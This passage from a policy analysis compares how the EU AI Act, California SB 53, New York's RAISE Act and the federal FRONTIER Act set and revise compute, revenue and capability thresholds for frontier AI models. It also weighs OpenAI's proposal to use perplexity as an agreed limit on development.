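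Relying on resilience also leaves hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers to pay for better defences, while the developer that released the dangerous model may pay nothing.

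## Changing a threshold, or judging capability instead

Better defences reduce the harm from dangerous models that no law covers. A government can also try to bring those models under the law by changing its threshold or by judging models by their capabilities.

### Who can move the number

In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission does this by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under a power given by the statute. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, but neither has to vote in favour.

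The definitions in California's SB 53 can change only if the legislature passes a bill. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend any changes. The department can recommend a higher or lower threshold or a different measure. It has to consider whether developers could tell in advance that a new definition would cover them, how simple it would be to apply, and whether outsiders could check who was covered. Most Californian bills pass in late summer and take effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. That delay is longer than the gap between the best open and closed models, which most estimates put at less than a year.

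New York relies more on rulemaking, which lets the office that administers the RAISE Act issue regulations without a new vote by the legislature. A regulation that changed the 10^26 or $500 million figure would need a clear basis in the act, because New York's courts don't let agencies rewrite the legislature's policy choices.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending, but not lower any of them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation was published.

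### What a one-way power takes for granted

The bill's criteria don't match this power. Under the US House of Representatives' text, the official must choose the numbers best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out those that don't. If a dangerous model were trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, meeting this standard would require a lower compute threshold, which the official would have no power to set. The official must also take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the number.

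Letting officials raise a threshold but not lower it makes sense if danger stays with the most advanced models. As the best models improve, a model trained with 10^26 operations becomes ordinary and defenders get used to what it can do. The main error is then covering too many models, and it grows as computing gets cheaper. The one-way rule also assures developers below the threshold that no official can lower it to cover them, though Congress still could with a new statute.

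The rule makes much less sense if danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a dangerous ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations when the bill becomes law would take about 2 × 10^25 two years later, when the first review is due. The threshold would then be almost five times too high, and the official could only raise it further. The states could do little about this, because the bill would bar them from adding similar duties.

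Each assumption probably suits a different threat. An old model's ability to exploit a particular software flaw loses value once everyone has installed the fix, but its advice on making a pathogen more harmful stays just as useful to an attacker after a better model is released.

### The dispute over 10^25

The EU's threshold determines which companies have to manage risks such as harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising it, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate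 from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

By February 2026, the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August, and as of December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25.

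Bertuzzi presents the issue as a test of how to combine adaptability with legal predictability. Raising the threshold would upset few companies' plans, since it would only relieve them of duties. The long review hurts predictability more, because a company that began planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations in early 2026 could not tell whether the finished model would carry systemic-risk duties.

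The evidence on whether to raise or lower the threshold is also mixed. The largest known training run used about fifty times the EU threshold, which suggests that 10^25 no longer marks the state of the art. But Kimi K2.5, an open model below the threshold, came close to the capability score of the model from that run, so a threshold meant to catch every model near the frontier of mid-2025 would have to be lower. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would depend more on its power to designate models below it. Yet the February note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission would set aside.

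### The EU's test of capability

Compute is only a shortcut in the EU scheme. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research summary last updated in October 2026, describes general-purpose models as regulated "according to their capabilities". Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if either of these is true:

- It has *high-impact capabilities*, which the act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Evaluators should establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The 10^25 figure creates a presumption that a model meets this condition.
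- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

The first condition, read literally, covers a model that matches the best in the world even if its training took only 10^24 FLOP and the European Commission has never looked at it. However, in its published answers to common questions, the Commission calls this the "compute threshold condition" and describes designation as the way to cover models below the threshold. A company with a highly capable model trained below the threshold could therefore reasonably wonder whether it has to notify the Commission without being asked.

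Designation brings the same duties as crossing the threshold. A company that objects can ask the Commission to reassess the model after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.

The capability test compares a model with the current best, so it keeps up with progress without amendment. But it has the same weakness as the federal bill's one-way power. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 might fall too far behind the most advanced models to meet the test in 2028, yet still be able to help. A fixed standard, such as giving a novice expert-level help with a listed pathogen, would avoid this but would be harder to write and test.

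### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure somewhere between a compute count and a test of dangerous abilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

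perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. Perplexity falls towards 1 as predictions improve. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, known as *loss*.

OpenAI published its own perplexity figures for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). These must be logarithms, since perplexity itself can't be below 1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements,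 and not cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed agreed limits of this kind a week later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The proposal is for voluntary limits on development, whereas the thresholds in AI laws only decide who has extra duties. But a legislature could also use perplexity as a trigger, which would fix one serious fault of compute. If a developer finds a way to halve the compute needed for a given level of prediction, its compute total falls but its model's perplexity doesn't change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from the evaluator METR who thinks perplexity is much better than compute for this reason,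 though not necessarily the right measure.

Perplexity has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed this out in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while releasing Anthropic's own loss figures and welcoming work on shared measures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI data in which GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also reports concerns from Anthropic's post that a limit on pre-training would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the intervening time to find better training methods. Caputo had already criticised compute laws for assuming that larger pre-training runs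 are the path to more capable models, and a perplexity limit depends on much the same assumption.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of this gap. Among open reasoning models built on models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a perplexity limit could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure they do, and developers who could no longer improve pre-training would presumably work harder on everything else.

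Perplexity is also awkward to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Take two models that are equally good at predicting a 1,000-word passage, each with a total loss of 1,200. One company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,700:

1,200 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 0.92  1,200 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 0.71

A limit of 0.8 per token would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim argues that Anthropic would be in that position, since it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A regulator could fix this by setting the limit per character instead of per token and testing every company's model on the same secret text. It would need to test each model as it stood after pre-training, because later training often makes a model worse at plain prediction.

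Gaming a perplexity limit is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

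Even honestly reported perplexity figures can rank two models wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model. For example, one model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of ten yes-or-no questions, while another gives it 0.99 on nine and 0.3 on the tenth. The first model gets all ten right and the second gets nine, but the second has the lower, and so better, perplexity, about 1.14 against 1.67. Such cases may matter little for broad comparisons over billions of tokens, but they could matter for a model close to a legal threshold.

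### How numbers and judgement hold up in practice

A compute threshold gives companies the most certainty, because they can estimate how much compute they will use before training. They can also forecast the model's loss fairly well. A test that compares a model with the best models available at the time is much harder to predict, because the result depends partly on what competitors release in the meantime. Allowing a company to rebut a wrong classification reduces the burden, but only after the company has prepared its case.

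Designation should be the fastest way to deal with one surprising model because the general rule doesn't have to be rewritten, but the regulator can act only as quickly as it gets evidence. Under the Digital Services Act, where the evidence is a count of users, the Commission took about a year to designate Temu after the site opened in the EU. Evidence of capability can come sooner because testers can start on an open model the day it appears. Testers need the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand access if the company keeps the model private.

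Few regulators could do this testing themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have staff who test models for hacking ability, but a state attorney general's office usually doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed outside bodies for this expertise. Applicants for a licence would have to show which benchmarks they would use and how they would keep them current, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technology made the holder's methods obsolete. But these bodies would assess only very large frontier developers, which would already have been identified by compute, revenue and spending thresholds. A law that used test results as its trigger would also need to make the tests compulsory, because otherwise developers could avoid coverage by not testing.

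Companies can challenge both kinds of decision in court, but a decision based on judgement gives them more to dispute. A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can contest the arithmetic, while a designated developer can contest the choice of benchmarks, how the testers prompted the model, and what counts as "equivalent" to the most advanced models. Court rulings on the Digital Services Act suggest that the Commission could protect itself by formally adopting its method first. Zalando lost its challenge to how the Commission counted its users, but Meta and TikTok won theirs because the Commission had not adopted its method through the proper procedure. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. If it did so before designating a model, a company would have less room to argue that officials had chosen the test to fit the result.

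In 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court ended federal courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An express power to raise a number is therefore safer in court than a vague power to cover dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act's criteria, a developer just above a threshold might still sue, arguing that the official had unreasonably refused to raise it, but no lawsuit could get the threshold lowered.

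### Joining triggers with "and" or "or"

When a law requires a developer to meet one condition *and* another, the second condition can only shrink the group it covers. When either condition is enough, the second can only enlarge it. The effect on the law's accuracy depends on how closely the added condition tracks danger. Six hypothetical developers illustrate this:

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Dangerous model? |
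|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes |
| Laboratory with no products | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Yes |
| Efficient open-model company | 6 × 10^24 | $200 million | Yes |
| Manufacturer | 1.1 × 10^26 | $50 billion | No |
| Supermarket chain | 10^22 | $80 billion | No |
| Chatbot start-up | 10^23 | $5 million | No |

With thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and a capability test that always gives the right answer, the possible rules do very differently:

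| Rule | Dangerous, covered | Harmless, covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Compute *and* revenue | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Compute *or* revenue | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Compute *and* capability | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Compute *or* capability | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Compute unless rebutted, *or* capability | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

California, New York and Illinois use the second rule for their heavier duties. Adding a revenue condition to the compute condition excludes the laboratory with no products, which is dangerous, but still covers the manufacturer, which isn't. For this group, the extra condition makes the law less accurate at identifying dangerous companies. It can still be worth having because it spares companies that can't afford the duties. Requiring either condition instead of both is no better, because it covers the supermarket and still misses the open-model company.

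The last rule resembles the EU's and would give the same results for these six developers at the EU's threshold of 10^25. Designation adds the open-model company, and rebuttal removes the manufacturer. If the capability test were perfect, it would work just as well without a compute threshold. But real tests make mistakes, and nobody can run them on every model. If a test wrongly flagged one in twenty harmless models, a regulator that ran it on 300 harmless models would flag about 15. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to test first.

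Whether a law joins its conditions with "and" or "or" also affects what changing a threshold later can do. Raising one threshold may exempt no companies if the conditions are joined with "or", because the other condition still covers the same companies. If they are joined with "and", lowering one threshold may add no companies. SB 1047's cost condition, for example, would have excluded cheap models however low the compute threshold was set. The FRONTIER Act joins its compute, revenue and spending conditions with "and", and its regulator could only raise the thresholds, so any change would either remove developers from a tier or leave the tier unchanged.
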